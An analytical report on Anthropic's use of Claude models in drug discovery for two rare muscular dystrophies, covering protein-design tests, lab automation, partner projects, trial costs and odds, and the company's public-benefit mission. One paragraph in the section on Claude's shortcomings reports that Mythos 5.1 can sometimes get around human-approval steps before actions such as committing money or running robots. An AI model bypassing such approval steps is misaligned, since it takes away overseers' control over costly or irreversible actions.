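The comparison with typical projects is rougher because the public database contains work by many groups with different methods, budgets and levels of skill. In the single-target test, Anthropic's models had up to 2,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors for each target. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is up to $7,500 per target, a trivial amount for a drug company but a lot for a student entering a competition. Adaptyv Bio's own contests offer a better comparison. For a protein called RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs were hits, compared with 3.7% of the contestants'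 entries, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winner from a field of 245.

How tightly a protein binds matters more for a medicine than whether it binds at all. The usual measure is the dissociation constant, K<sub>D</sub>, the concentration at which half of the target's binding sites are occupied. In the simplest case, the occupied share at any concentration c is

c / (c + K<sub>D</sub>)

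A lower K<sub>D</sub> therefore means tighter binding. A drug with a K<sub>D</sub> of 10 nanomolar needs a concentration of 90 nanomolar to occupy 90% of the sites, while one with a K<sub>D</sub> of 1 nanomolar needs only 9. Anthropic counted designs with a K<sub>D</sub> below 10 nanomolar as high-affinity binders and found some for at least six of the 15 targets. It also reported that on three targets, Mythos 5.1's designs bound ten times as tightly as the best contest entries. For one of these, a Nipah virus protein, the comparison covers only entries aimed at the same region of the protein. A contestant who targeted a different region did about as well as Claude.

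These results apply only partly to Mithril's antibodies. Anthropic acknowledges that minibinders are seldom used as drugs. Antibodies bind mostly with flexible loops, whose shapes are harder to predict than those of the rigid coils that make up most minibinders, and a bispecific antibody needs two working arms in one molecule. The published accounts credit Claude with coordinating and planning Mithril's work but don't present the antibody as Claude's design.

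Opus 4.8 designed binders for TNFα, a protein that causes inflammation, and some of them bound the human, monkey and mouse versions. This is directly useful for a program that depends on mice, because developers can test the same molecule in animals that they later give to patients. If an antibody binds only the human protein, they have to make a second one for the mice and hope that the two behave alike.

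Another of the successful targets, GDF-8, shows that a good binder may not be an effective treatment. GDF-8, better known as myostatin, holds back muscle growth. Drug companies have made good antibodies against it and tried them in muscular dystrophy. The antibodies reached their target, but the patients did not get much stronger.

### The laboratory and its instruments

Claude produced each set of designs in a day or two, but laboratory testing took weeks. As design gets faster, a larger share of the time goes to experiments, which is a good reason for Anthropic to have its own laboratory. Its staff can run a small test there without negotiating a contract or waiting for a supplier to have room. Reuters presented the laboratory, in the San Francisco Bay Area, as a sign that the company's biology work had moved beyond computer evaluations.

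A company spokesperson reportedly said that the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. That is plausible, since Anthropic also needs to know how well its models guide other kinds of real experiments, including dangerous ones. This broader purpose makes the laboratory weaker evidence of commitment to neglected diseases, because the company would have uses for it even if it dropped both muscular dystrophy programs.

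In August 2026 Anthropic released an early version of the Model Hardware Standard, which gives Claude a common way to operate laboratory instruments. Equipment makers usually supply their own software and file formats, so connecting a robot from one company to a measuring device from another can take a specialist days. 凤凰网 reports that in a test with Genentech, researchers used the standard to connect an automatic pipette, a robotic arm and a detector, and to automate a measurement of protein concentration. Laboratories make this measurement constantly, because they can't interpret most antibody experiments without knowing how much antibody they used.

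Genentech has larger plans for such systems. Aviv Regev, its head of research, says in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, an advertisement for Claude, that her company is building the basis for "autonomous, closed-loop discovery", in which a model designs an experiment, machines carry it out and the results go straight into the next design. Measuring protein concentration is a modest start toward that. For the muscular dystrophy programs, such a loop could speed up the search for an antibody that binds well. It could do much less for the mouse experiments, where someone has to breed the animals, dose them for weeks and test their strength.

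Interpreting instrument data is also slow. In the second test from August, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a two-sentence request and the raw files from a contract laboratory's check on one compound. The files came from two standard methods: nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how a molecule's hydrogen atoms are arranged; and liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry, which shows a sample's purity and the weight of its molecules. Claude had no access to the manufacturers' software and had to work out one of the file formats itself. It returned the analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

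The laboratory's chemist was also quick, spending about two minutes on each magnetic resonance result. But the finished report arrived four days after the first measurement because samples are handled in a queue. A developer who receives the raw files can skip most of that wait, and the days saved add up for someone like Tranbarger, who awaits results from 11 laboratories. However, this was a single sample of an ordinary small molecule, and antibodies, which are more than a hundred times heavier, need different tests.

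### Access to the strongest models

Anthropic doesn't let most customers use its best models for this work. A model that can design a protein to treat a disease may also help someone design a biological weapon, so the company sells the same model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is available to anyone, but it passes questions about life science research to the less capable Opus models. Mythos 5.1 answers more of them and is available only to vetted users.

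Anthropic launched the Life Sciences Verification Program on 17 September 2026 to vet institutions, and it reviews the credentials, security and ethics of those that apply. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic lifts its blocks on drug discovery and clinical development for institutions that pass. Anthropic then relies more on checking afterward what they did and less on refusing requests when they are made, and other safeguards stay in place.

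This affects who can copy Mithril. Tranbarger now works inside the company that makes the models, but a new one-person company would have to pass a security review designed for institutions or use an Opus model instead. Having only Opus would matter less for contracts and scheduling than for the hardest tasks the models can do, and Opus models did well in the protein tests.

At first, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organizations in the United States, and said it was working with the government to admit others, including some abroad. Much of the research on tropical diseases happens outside the United States. DNDi, for example, is based in Geneva and runs its trials largely in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some of its work also involves live parasites and other infectious organisms, and may draw closer scrutiny than research on an inherited muscle disease. Anthropic's safety restrictions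 could therefore make its tools harder to use on tropical diseases than on rare ones.

### BigHat

A hit has to become a lead, a molecule with the stability and other properties of a drug candidate. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who runs the AI drug company Xaira Therapeutics, says in SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* that companies can now produce tightly binding antibodies against a large share of targets and are moving on to this stage. He expects fast progress but doesn't think companies will be able to get a finished candidate at the press of a button anytime soon.

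BigHat Biosciences, one of Anthropic's six research partners, works on this stage. It wanted to improve two antibody fragments, one that recognizes cancer cells and one that keeps a drug in the body longer. BigHat connected Claude to the system that stores its experimental data, and Claude proposed changes to the fragments. The company's automated laboratory made and tested about 1,010 variants in roughly ten weeks, and the results informed the next proposals.

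Partway through, the team began to suspect that its standard measure of stability was misleading. Claude and the researchers went back to the raw data, chose a different measure and changed the test procedure. This may be the most valuable part of the account, because a team that optimizes for a faulty measure gets molecules that score well but work badly, and may not find out until much later.

Binding improved more than tenfold in the best case, heat tolerance rose by 18°C in the fragment that recognizes cancer cells, and the other fragment clumped more than 100 times slower. Mithril's antibodies will need these qualities because patients would take them for life. Clumps in an injected antibody can provoke the immune system, which may then attack the drug. An unstable antibody is also harder to store and to concentrate into a small injection, which matters when the patient is a young child.

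BigHat had machine learning and an automated laboratory before it started using Claude, and nobody ran the same project without Claude for comparison. The results show that Claude can take part in this kind of work at a good pace, but not how much faster or better it made the work.

### Enveda

Before a trial, a drug developer must show that each batch met strict standards and give the regulator a full description of the manufacturing process. Enveda, another partner, connected its manufacturing files to Claude and had it look for problems in 1,061 pages that people had already reviewed.

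Claude flagged all 11 problems the reviewers had found and, in one run, seven more that they had missed. 凤凰网 reports that the review took 2.8 hours with Claude, including the time people spent checking its output, compared with 25.9 hours without it. The pace rose from about 41 pages an hour to nearly 380.

Claude caught everything the reviewers caught, so it probably overlooked few errors of the kind that people notice. Both could still have missed a subtler one, such as a number that is wrong in the same way throughout. False alarms also matter, because they take time to check and reviewers who see too many begin to skim. The total of 2.8 hours suggests that Claude raised few.

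Claude also wrote first drafts of two important regulatory documents. One took four hours, compared with the roughly three months a person would have needed. Enveda's normal review found one minor error in the other. For Anthropic's own programs, three months is a noticeable share of the two years left before a possible trial in late 2028, but saving that time would help only if nothing else were delaying the application. An antibody application also has more to describe than most, because living cells make the drug and small changes in how they grow can alter it.

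### The other four partners

The remaining partners are mostly working on common diseases or on methods that could apply to any disease.

- Generate Biomedicines is adapting CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer, for use against solid tumors. With Claude, six of its scientists shortened part of the genetic instructions by about 70%, and the cells then made about ten times as many of the receptors that recognize tumor cells.
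- Divergence Labs wants to treat food allergy with an antibody that pulls IgE, the molecule behind allergic reactions, off immune cells. Claude generated about 35,000 designs in a month, and early tests found three that bind IgE and 20 that detach it.
- The Column Group wants to use Pleiades, which is not tied to one disease, to see whether cheaper research persuades investors to back riskier ideas.
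- Bristol Myers Squibb is using Claude to assess the trial plan and chances of success of a drug in early human trials, probably for a cancer or blood disease given the executive in charge, and plans to expand the work in 2027.

Divergence's project most closely resembles Mithril's, because both drugs need two different binding parts in one antibody. Divergence has found candidates for each part but has not yet combined them. Pleiades comes closest to the economic problem behind neglected diseases. If investors do take more risks when early research gets cheaper, some of the money may go to rare diseases, but it could just as well go to riskier drugs for common ones.

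So far, the muscular dystrophies are the only neglected diseases Anthropic has described in detail, and most of what it has learned from partners comes from better-funded fields.

### Where Claude fell short

Anthropic said in October that it had learned from the partnerships which improvements Claude would need, and had ranked them. It has not published the ranking, but its own test results show several weaknesses.

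Claude designed 90 minibinders for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein with a smooth, flexible surface, and none was a confirmed hit. It got three hits, all fairly weak, against BBF-14, an artificial protein unlike any in nature. Mythos Preview failed on TNFα, where the generally weaker Opus 4.8 succeeded, and Anthropic doesn't know why. A developer with a difficult target may therefore have to try more than one model.

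The failures matter for neglected diseases because most of the test proteins were well studied. Claude had to check that its designs were original, and the test included newer targets to make copying less likely. But the specialist programs it relied on were trained on known protein structures and are likely to be less reliable on a protein that few people have studied. This is less of a problem for Mithril's first target than for many others, because researchers have studied laminins for decades.

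Claude also made a mistake in its first analysis of the chemical sample. The laboratory had added heavy water, which should make certain peaks shrink or vanish. Claude reported that all four suspect peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had. It corrected the error without help, which is encouraging, but a scientist who relied on the first answer would have been wrong about two of the peaks.

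Once Claude can send emails and operate machines, it also matters whether it respects limits on its actions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its predecessor to ignore explicit limits, but can still sometimes get around steps where a person is supposed to approve an action. In a drug program, such a step might come before Claude commits money to a contract or starts a robot on a scarce sample. Anthropic's automated safety tests also cover very long tasks and groups of agents less well than other work, and running a dozen programs through outside laboratories would involve both. The time needed to watch for such errors will limit how many programs one person can run.

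## What separates the mouse results from a medicine

Anthropic's fastest program, the antibody for LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy, could be ready for a first human trial in late 2028 if the candidate keeps doing well. In the about two years before then, the team has to choose a final molecule, have it made to the standard for human use, test its safety in animals and apply to the FDA.

### The steps before a first trial

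These are rough industry figures for an antibody whose developer pays contractors to do the work. A difficult molecule can cost much more.

| Step | Usual time | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the final molecule | 6–12 months | $1–3 million |
| Manufacturing for human use | 12–18 months | $5–12 million |
| Animal safety studies | 6–12 months | $2–5 million |
| Writing the IND, and the FDA's 30-day review | 3–5 months | Under $1 million |

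The total of roughly $8 million to $21 million is consistent with figures from Sertkaya and colleagues, which imply about $12 million of direct preclinical spending on an average successful drug. Safety studies can start with an early batch, so the steps overlap and a developer usually needs 15 to 18 months to get from a final molecule to an IND. To apply in September 2028, Anthropic would have to choose its final molecule between March and June 2027.

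Mithril may not have chosen the final version of its antibody yet. 日本時事新聞 reports that strength doubled in mice given one version, which implies that Mithril tested at least two. The final version has to bind the human proteins well, stay stable in storage and last long enough in the blood. Candidates often fail at this step because a change that improves one property worsens another. AI can save the most time here, as BigHat's ten weeks of redesign suggest. But if the molecule changes much, the team has to repeat the mouse experiments, which takes months.

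Manufacturing is slower. The manufacturer has to find a cell that makes plenty of the antibody and keeps doing so, then repeat the process in a plant that documents every ingredient and step. Bispecific antibodies are harder to make because many of them consist of four different chains, and if the chains paired at random, only one molecule in eight would have the right arrangement. Engineers can shape the chains so that the correct ones fit together, but they still have to remove any molecules that pair incorrectly.

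Pfizer's antibody for the α-dystroglycanopathies was hard to produce. Zhong and colleagues found that, with the standard procedure, only about half of the purified protein was in its main, intact form. The procedure that made the antibody work raised that share to 84% but cut the yield to about 1 milligram per liter.

An ordinary antibody process yields grams per liter. At 2 grams per liter, with half lost in purification, a 200-liter batch would give 200 grams. That is enough to treat 38 children weighing 20 kilograms each for a year, at 10 milligrams per kilogram every two weeks, so one good batch could supply an early trial. Most of the expense is in setting up and checking the process, which costs almost the same for 20 patients as for 2,000. Claude can suggest growing conditions and check batch records, but it can't shorten the time needed to grow the cells or complete a 12-month storage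 test.

The safety studies need animals whose proteins the antibody recognizes, which usually means monkeys. Laminin α4, which one arm of Mithril's antibody binds, is plentiful in the walls of small blood vessels, so the vessels might take up much of each dose before it reaches the muscle. A monkey study could show whether the antibody harms the vessels, but not what happens when a lot of it collects in diseased muscle. The monkeys' immune systems can also clear the antibody, in which case the researchers would learn nothing about long exposure.

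AI helps mainly with the paperwork at this stage. *Anthropic launches Claude for Life Sciences to speed up drug discovery* (Çelebi, 2025) describes a demonstration in which Claude compared two dosing plans from preclinical studies and wrote a report for regulators in minutes instead of days. The animal studies themselves still require months of dosing.

The IND is the step where AI can remove the largest share of the work, since Claude has already drafted regulatory documents for Enveda in hours. But nobody can finish the application until the last safety results arrive. The FDA places roughly one in ten new applications on clinical hold, which means the trial can't start until the developer has answered the agency's concerns. A hold usually delays a program by months and seldom ends it. Here, a hold would most likely concern the starting dose or the plan to treat children.

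### Why these diseases are hard to test

The University of Basel group working on a LAMA2 gene therapy told Technology Networks that Switzerland has 19 affected families. At the same rate, the United States would have about 720, not far from the earlier estimate of 600 patients. Some patients would be too ill or too old for a trial, or would live too far from a participating hospital.

A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each of two equal groups for an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit at the usual threshold:

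n ≈ 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

Here δ is the average difference the drug makes to patients' scores, and σ is how much the change in score varies between patients. Suppose untreated children lose an average of 2 points a year on a movement scale, and σ is 4 points. A one-year trial would need 63 children per group to test a drug that stopped the decline completely. For a drug that halved the decline, it would need 251 per group, or about 500 in total, which is most of the patients in the country. Slow, varied decline is therefore as much of a problem as rarity. A longer trial helps because the difference between the groups has time to grow, but it costs more and keeps the untreated children waiting.

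Choosing the scale is difficult as well. Doctors can't use a timed walk for most patients with severe LAMA2 disease, because they never learn to walk. Breathing tests require a child old enough to follow instructions. Scales for infants record whether a baby can lift an arm or hold up its head, which tells doctors little about a teenager. Young children also gain skills as they grow, even while their muscles deteriorate, so a rising score may come from age rather than the drug. No single measure covers the whole range of patients, and a developer that restricts the trial to one kind of patient has fewer to recruit.

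A placebo group would make the result easier to believe, but some children would get inactive infusions for a year while losing muscle they would probably not regain. US rules allow more than a slight risk to a child in research mainly when the child may benefit directly, and a child on placebo can't benefit from the drug. Muscle biopsies and surgically implanted infusion lines are therefore hard to justify in the placebo group. Anthropic could reduce the risk by starting with healthy adults or adults who have mild LAMA2 disease, although researchers would learn little from healthy muscle about how the antibody works.

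### Trial designs and approval routes

Instead of using a placebo group, researchers can compare treated patients with records of similar patients who never took the drug. The Biotech Times' *Dyne Therapeutics to share one-year ACHIEVE DM1 data at WMS and AANEM* (2026) describes a comparison of patients treated for myotonic dystrophy, another inherited muscle disease, with matched patients from a study of the disease's natural course. This method works best when the untreated disease is predictable and the benefit is large. The FDA approved a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy in 2019 largely because treated infants survived and learned to sit, which untreated infants with the severe form almost never do. LAMA2 disease varies more from patient to patient. Treated children may also do better for reasons other than the drug, since families who join a trial may get better care and children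 may try harder in strength tests when everybody hopes the drug will work.

With an antibody, researchers could also give every child the drug and compare a low dose with a high one, or give half the children a placebo for six months before switching them to the antibody. A dose comparison avoids the placebo, but it can't distinguish two equally effective doses from two ineffective ones. A trial for the α-dystroglycanopathies could also enroll children with several genetic forms.

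Several US rules and programs could shorten the path to approval, but some of the newest were written for other kinds of treatment.

| Route | What it offers | Does it suit Mithril's antibodies? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast track and breakthrough status | More contact with the FDA and earlier review of finished parts | Yes, though breakthrough status requires early results in patients |
| Accelerated approval | Approval on a laboratory measure likely to predict benefit | Legally yes, but no suitable measure is ready |
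| Rare Disease Evidence Principles, 2025 | Approval on one trial plus strong supporting evidence | Probably for LAMA2 disease, but not for type 2I |
| Plausible mechanism pathway, 2025–26 | Approval on evidence from very few patients | Probably not, since it is mainly for gene editing and similar tailored treatments |
| Regenerative medicine status | Similar to breakthrough status | No, it covers cell and gene therapies |
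| Shorter monkey studies, proposed December 2025 | Less animal testing for antibodies | No, the proposal covers antibodies with one target |

The Rare Disease Evidence Principles look the most promising. They cover diseases with a known genetic cause, serious progressive decline, no adequate treatment and very few patients, generally fewer than 1,000 in the United States. Based on the available patient counts, LAMA2 disease meets these conditions, though the FDA might question whether patients decline fast enough. Type 2I has too many patients and now has an approved drug.

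Accelerated approval is less useful for Mithril's antibodies than for drugs that restore a missing protein or sugar chain. Developers of drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy have won it by showing that patients' muscles made some dystrophin, and BridgeBio could measure how much α-dystroglycan regained its sugar chain. Mithril's antibodies restore neither laminin α2 nor the sugar chain. A biopsy could show that the antibody had reached the muscle, but not that the bridge it forms held under strain. Doctors could measure creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks into the blood from torn muscle fibers, but its level also falls when a patient has less muscle left. Anthropic would need to show that one of these measures, or a similar one, predicts strength, and it could start testing that in mice now.

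### The chance of approval

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the trade group cited earlier, followed drug programs through each stage of human testing. In the latest edition of its report, rare disease drugs entering phase 1 had a 17.0% chance of approval, down from 25.3% in the previous edition. The stage-by-stage figures for rare diseases below come from the previous edition.

| Step | All drugs, 2011–2020 | Rare diseases, 2006–2015 |
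|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 28.9% | 50.6% |
| Phase 3 to application | 57.8% | 73.6% |
| Application to approval | 90.6% | 89.2% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 7.9% | 25.3% |

Mithril's program also has to reach phase 1. Researchers at Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 that about 85% of programs get through the work of improving the molecule and 69% of those get through preclinical testing. Multiplying these by the newer rare disease figure gives

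0.85 × 0.69 × 0.17 ≈ 0.10

or a one in ten chance of approval. With the older rare disease figure it would be 15%, and with the rate for all drugs 5%. It would be wrong to multiply the result again by the 2.6-fold advantage that Minikel and colleagues found for genetically supported targets, because most rare diseases are genetic and their success rates already include much of that advantage.

A one in ten chance of approval seems reasonable for the LAMA2 antibody. The mouse results and BridgeBio's success count in its favor, but no drug of this kind has been through human trials. The α-dystroglycanopathy program probably has a slightly lower chance. Mithril has reported no mouse results for it, so the best animal evidence is still the work by Cheng and Zhu. If each program had a 10% chance and the two were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one approval. The real figure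 is lower because both programs rely on the same basic idea and could fail for the same reason.

These odds make Kauderer-Abrams's plan for one person to run ten or twenty programs easier to understand. Twenty independent programs at 10% each would have an 88% chance of producing at least one medicine. But by the Eli Lilly estimates, about twelve of the twenty would reach human trials, which would all need funding.

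### How much time AI could save

Narasimhan's estimate that AI could cut development from about 12 years to seven or eight rests on three kinds of delay: finding information, organizing work, and waiting for biology. Biology takes 7.2 of the 12 years, and he told the June audience that "the biological latency we're stuck with". The other two take 4.8 years between them. If AI removes a share r of that, development takes

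7.2 + 4.8 × (1 − r) years

Removing all 4.8 years of delay would leave 7.2 years, so seven is slightly out of reach on Narasimhan's own figures. Reaching eight years would require removing 83% of the delay, and removing half would give a total of 9.6 years. MedCity News quotes Narasimhan as expecting AI to bring the delay from finding information almost to zero but only to reduce the organizational delay "significantly". If each accounts for 2.4 years and the information delay disappears, the organizational delay would have to fall by two-thirds to reach eight years.

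Large cuts of this kind are plausible inside one company. Bristol Myers Squibb aims to use AI to shorten its development cycles by 30%, and its chief executive, Chris Boerner, said it was on course to beat that target. A 30% cut to all 12 years would leave 8.4. Claude gave the company's staff an initial analysis of their development options from one prompt, work that would otherwise have taken days. But much of the organizational delay occurs outside the developer, in hospitals' contracts, ethics committees and the search for patients, and faster analysis does little to shorten it. Finishing a document a month sooner also doesn't help if the team is still waiting for an animal study.

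Kauderer-Abrams has been more cautious about trials than about the rest of the process. Çelebi reports that he said in October 2025 that AI could not shorten clinical trials. In Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process*, he also said it was "too early to call" whether AI had sped up drug discovery as people had hoped, because the first AI-designed drugs were only then entering early trials. SynBioBeta reports that Anthropic wants to compress life sciences research and development tenfold, which would cut the 12 years Narasimhan describes to 14 months. Even without any other delays, the biological part would have to shrink to a sixth of its present length. A tenfold gain is conceivable for designing molecules or writing documents, but not for a one-year trial in children with a slow disease.

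Rare disease programs can also save biological time by running fewer and smaller trials. BridgeBio started its phase 2 trial of ribitol in 2021 and won approval in November 2026. If Anthropic's antibody moved as quickly from a first trial in late 2028, it would reach patients in about 2034. If the final molecule is ready in spring 2027, Narasimhan's eight-year timeline would end in 2035 and his 12-year timeline in 2039. The FDA's willingness to accept smaller trials may therefore save as much time as AI does.

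### Whether AI could double the success rate

Narasimhan also hopes to raise the industry's success rate from about 8% to 16%. The Decoder reports that he expects better safety predictions and better molecules to help, while the effect of choosing patients more carefully remains unclear.

If AI prevented every failure in phase 1, where researchers mainly look for safety problems, the overall success rate for all drugs would rise from 7.9% to 15.1%, just short of his goal. Nobody expects perfect prediction, so much of the gain would have to come from phase 2, where many drugs fail because they don't help patients enough. Success there depends largely on choosing the right target, a problem Narasimhan says AI has largely not solved. The goal is less daunting if the improvement is shared equally among the three phases, which would require success rates of about 66% in phase 1, 37% in phase 2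 and 73% in phase 3. Between 2006 and 2015, rare disease drugs did clearly better than that in the first two phases and about as well in the third.

The goal is therefore realistic for the industry over time, but rare disease drugs already exceed it. Marc Tessier-Lavigne of Xaira attributes two-thirds of clinical failures to developers' inability to find the right patients. If he is right, AI could help a great deal with common diseases, where doctors often can't tell who will respond. It would help less with LAMA2 disease, because a genetic test already identifies the patients. Only experiments can show whether Mithril's antibody reaches the muscle, whether the bridge holds and whether patients can tolerate the drug for years.

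### Who would pay for the trials

Anthropic has not said who would pay for or run a human trial. In June it described its own programs as preclinical. In October it gave the late 2028 date and said it planned to expand its drug development work. The company reportedly intends to extend Claude's role into human trials, which it could do by helping partners that already run them. None of this commits Anthropic to being the sponsor, the organization legally responsible for a trial.

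Anthropic could easily afford the first trial. A trial in 15 to 20 children might cost $10 million to $20 million, and a later one meant to support approval perhaps $40 million to $80 million. These are loose estimates, but both are well below the roughly $400 million in stock that Anthropic paid for Coefficient Bio. Lack of experience is the bigger difficulty. A sponsor has to monitor patients' safety, report serious side effects quickly and keep making the drug for years, including for children who are doing well on it when the trial ends. Anthropic could hire a firm such as ICON to do much of the daily work, but Anthropic would still be legally responsible.

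Outside observers, including Deutscher, commonly guess that Anthropic will license its candidates to drug companies. A buyer would want stronger evidence than eight untreated mice provide, so Anthropic might first have to pay for the safety studies and perhaps the first trial. Novartis has relevant experience because it sells the gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy. But its chief executive sits on Anthropic's board, so both companies would have to keep him out of the negotiations, though there is no sign of such a deal.

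Charities are another possible source of money. AFM-Téléthon, a French charity that raises money for research on muscle diseases, follows LAMA2 work and lists it under basic and preclinical research. Tranbarger also has experience with charities from his time on the board of Cure Rare Disease. But a charity that could fund a small first trial might struggle to pay for a larger one and for years of manufacturing.

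The Basel group's gene therapy for LAMA2 is promising but has no sponsor for a trial. The researchers have published their mouse data, built links with clinics and patient groups, and heard from parents who want their children in a trial. Technology Networks lists the main obstacles as the small number of patients, the high cost of production and the risks of gene therapy. An antibody avoids some of the gene therapy risks but would serve just as few patients. Hospitals need many months to approve and prepare for a trial, so to start one in late 2028, Anthropic would have to find a sponsor or become the sponsor itself by early that year.

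## How the choice fits Anthropic's public-benefit mission

Anthropic's executives say that the drug programs serve its mission, and because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, that mission has some legal force.

### What the charter requires

The benefit named in Anthropic's charter concerns AI, not medicine. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, states the benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Willison (2026), an earlier version from 2021 promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Either version could cover a treatment for muscular dystrophy, but also almost any other useful application of AI.

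Anthropic has shareholders who hope for a profit, so The Decoder was wrong to call its mission "nonprofit". Those shareholders have included the public since 19 November 2026, when the shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. They opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less, but given the strong opening, it doesn't seem to have deterred many of them.

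Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. Delaware law doesn't set how much weight each should get. A court will normally accept the directors' decision if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in it, and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. Anthropic's directors could therefore easily defend either spending $100 million on a rare disease or stopping that work.

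Only shareholders can sue over this balance. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's valuation in May, 2% would have cost about $19 billion, so the listing has given many more shareholders the right to sue. Patients, charities and the public still don't have that right. The parents of a child with LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy, for example, could challenge a decision to drop the program only if they owned enough stock.

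The law also requires the company to give shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, including the objectives the board has set and how the board measures progress. The board could set a target for neglected diseases, but it doesn't have to. The law doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it.

An ordinary corporation can also help patients who can't pay. Merck, for example, has given away ivermectin, a treatment for river blindness, since 1987. Directors of ordinary corporations can usually justify such a program by its benefits to the company's reputation and staff. Anthropic's legal form gives its directors a firmer defense if a shareholder objects, but it doesn't require them to choose a neglected disease.

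Anthropic has added a safeguard of its own, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. According to the filing, they are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Medicine isn't on that list, but two of the first trustees, whom Anthropic named in 2023, came from global health. Neil Buddy Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which negotiates cheaper medicines for poor countries, and Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, which supports deworming programs for children.

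The trust appoints directors but doesn't choose projects. If the trustees thought Anthropic was neglecting its mission, their main remedy would be to replace directors, a drastic response to the fate of one drug program. Anthropic's seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust. In practice, the future of the muscular dystrophy programs depends on what the founders and executives want.

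### From faster science to medicine

Anthropic's charter mentions only AI, so the company has had to explain how medicine fits. When it launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, it called faster scientific progress "a core part" of its public benefit mission. It said it wanted to build tools that help researchers make discoveries, and eventually AI models that make discoveries by themselves. A drug program serves both aims if it produces a medicine and Anthropic learns from it how to improve the models.

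Dario Amodei had made a fuller case a year earlier in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He meant AI that does a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments and inventing new methods, rather than only analyzing data. He thought much of the progress in biology comes from a few broadly useful inventions, such as gene editing, and that many capable AI systems could find more of them sooner. He accepted that experiments and trials would still take time, but expected very effective drugs to get through trials faster. Jonah Cool, who helped present the drug programs in June, told Fortune that the essay had inspired him (*Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, 2026).

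Amodei's essay supports working on medicine more strongly than it supports starting with these two diseases. He expected gene editing to cure most genetic diseases, but thought those affecting a large share of the body's cells might be cured last. Muscular dystrophies fall into this group because muscle makes up a third or more of most people's weight. An antibody avoids part of the problem because it doesn't have to change the genes in every muscle fiber, but it still has to reach the fibers.

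Amodei was also more confident that AI would produce the inventions than that its benefits would reach poor countries. Working on diseases without a market is a sensible response to that worry, but the two muscular dystrophies lack a market because they are rare, not because their patients are poor.

Anthropic repeated the essay's ambitions to investors in its share sale documents. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes a passage that lists diseases AI may cure, including rare genetic diseases, the major infectious diseases, Alzheimer's and heart disease. Anthropic also told investors that Claude had already helped it discover a molecular machine that might become a gene editing tool. Elsewhere it acknowledged that spreading AI's benefits is partly "in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company". Neglected diseases illustrate that tension,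 since a treatment could help patients a great deal but earn investors very little.

### What would have happened without Anthropic

A drug program does more for the mission if nobody else would have paid for it. The first two programs are weaker examples of this than they look, because Mithril had started both with Atlas Venture's money.

Still, Mithril would have needed far more money to complete human trials, and a new investor might have hesitated because its mouse experiment was small. But the approval of BridgeBio's drug in November would have helped Mithril raise money by showing that a treatment for one of these diseases could sell at a very high price.

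Suppose Mithril had a 50% chance of finding the money by itself, Anthropic will provide whatever the LAMA2 program needs, and a fully funded program has a 10% chance of approval. The purchase then raised the chance of approval from 5% to 10%. Anthropic could claim half of any benefit, plus whatever time its scientists and models save. If Anthropic doesn't pay for the trials or find someone who will, it may have added almost nothing.

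Other groups' work also reduces the antibody's likely benefit, because fewer patients with LAMA2 disease will need it if the University of Basel's gene therapy or Modalis's treatment works. But each project will probably fail, as most do, so patients are better off with several attempts than with one. Anthropic could make the most difference for people with the α-dystroglycanopathies that BridgeBio's drug doesn't cover.

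The argument would be stronger for future programs if Anthropic deliberately chose diseases that a firm like Atlas Venture would turn down.

### How much illness the drugs could relieve

About 600 people in the United States may have LAMA2 disease, and Europe probably has a similar number. Limb-girdle type 2I, the best-studied α-dystroglycanopathy, affects about 6,000 to 8,000 people in the two regions combined. Antibodies that worked for all of these patients would therefore help fewer than 10,000 people, many of whom can take BridgeBio's drug now or may be able to soon.

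Some infections of poor countries affect far more people. Chagas disease, which the World Health Organization (WHO) lists as a neglected tropical disease, is a parasitic infection spread by insects, mainly in Latin America. WHO estimates that more than 7 million people have it and more than 10,000 die of it each year. It eventually damages the heart or digestive system in about three in ten infected people. The two available drugs are about 50 years old. Treatment usually takes two months, side effects are common, and the drugs work less well once someone has been infected for years.

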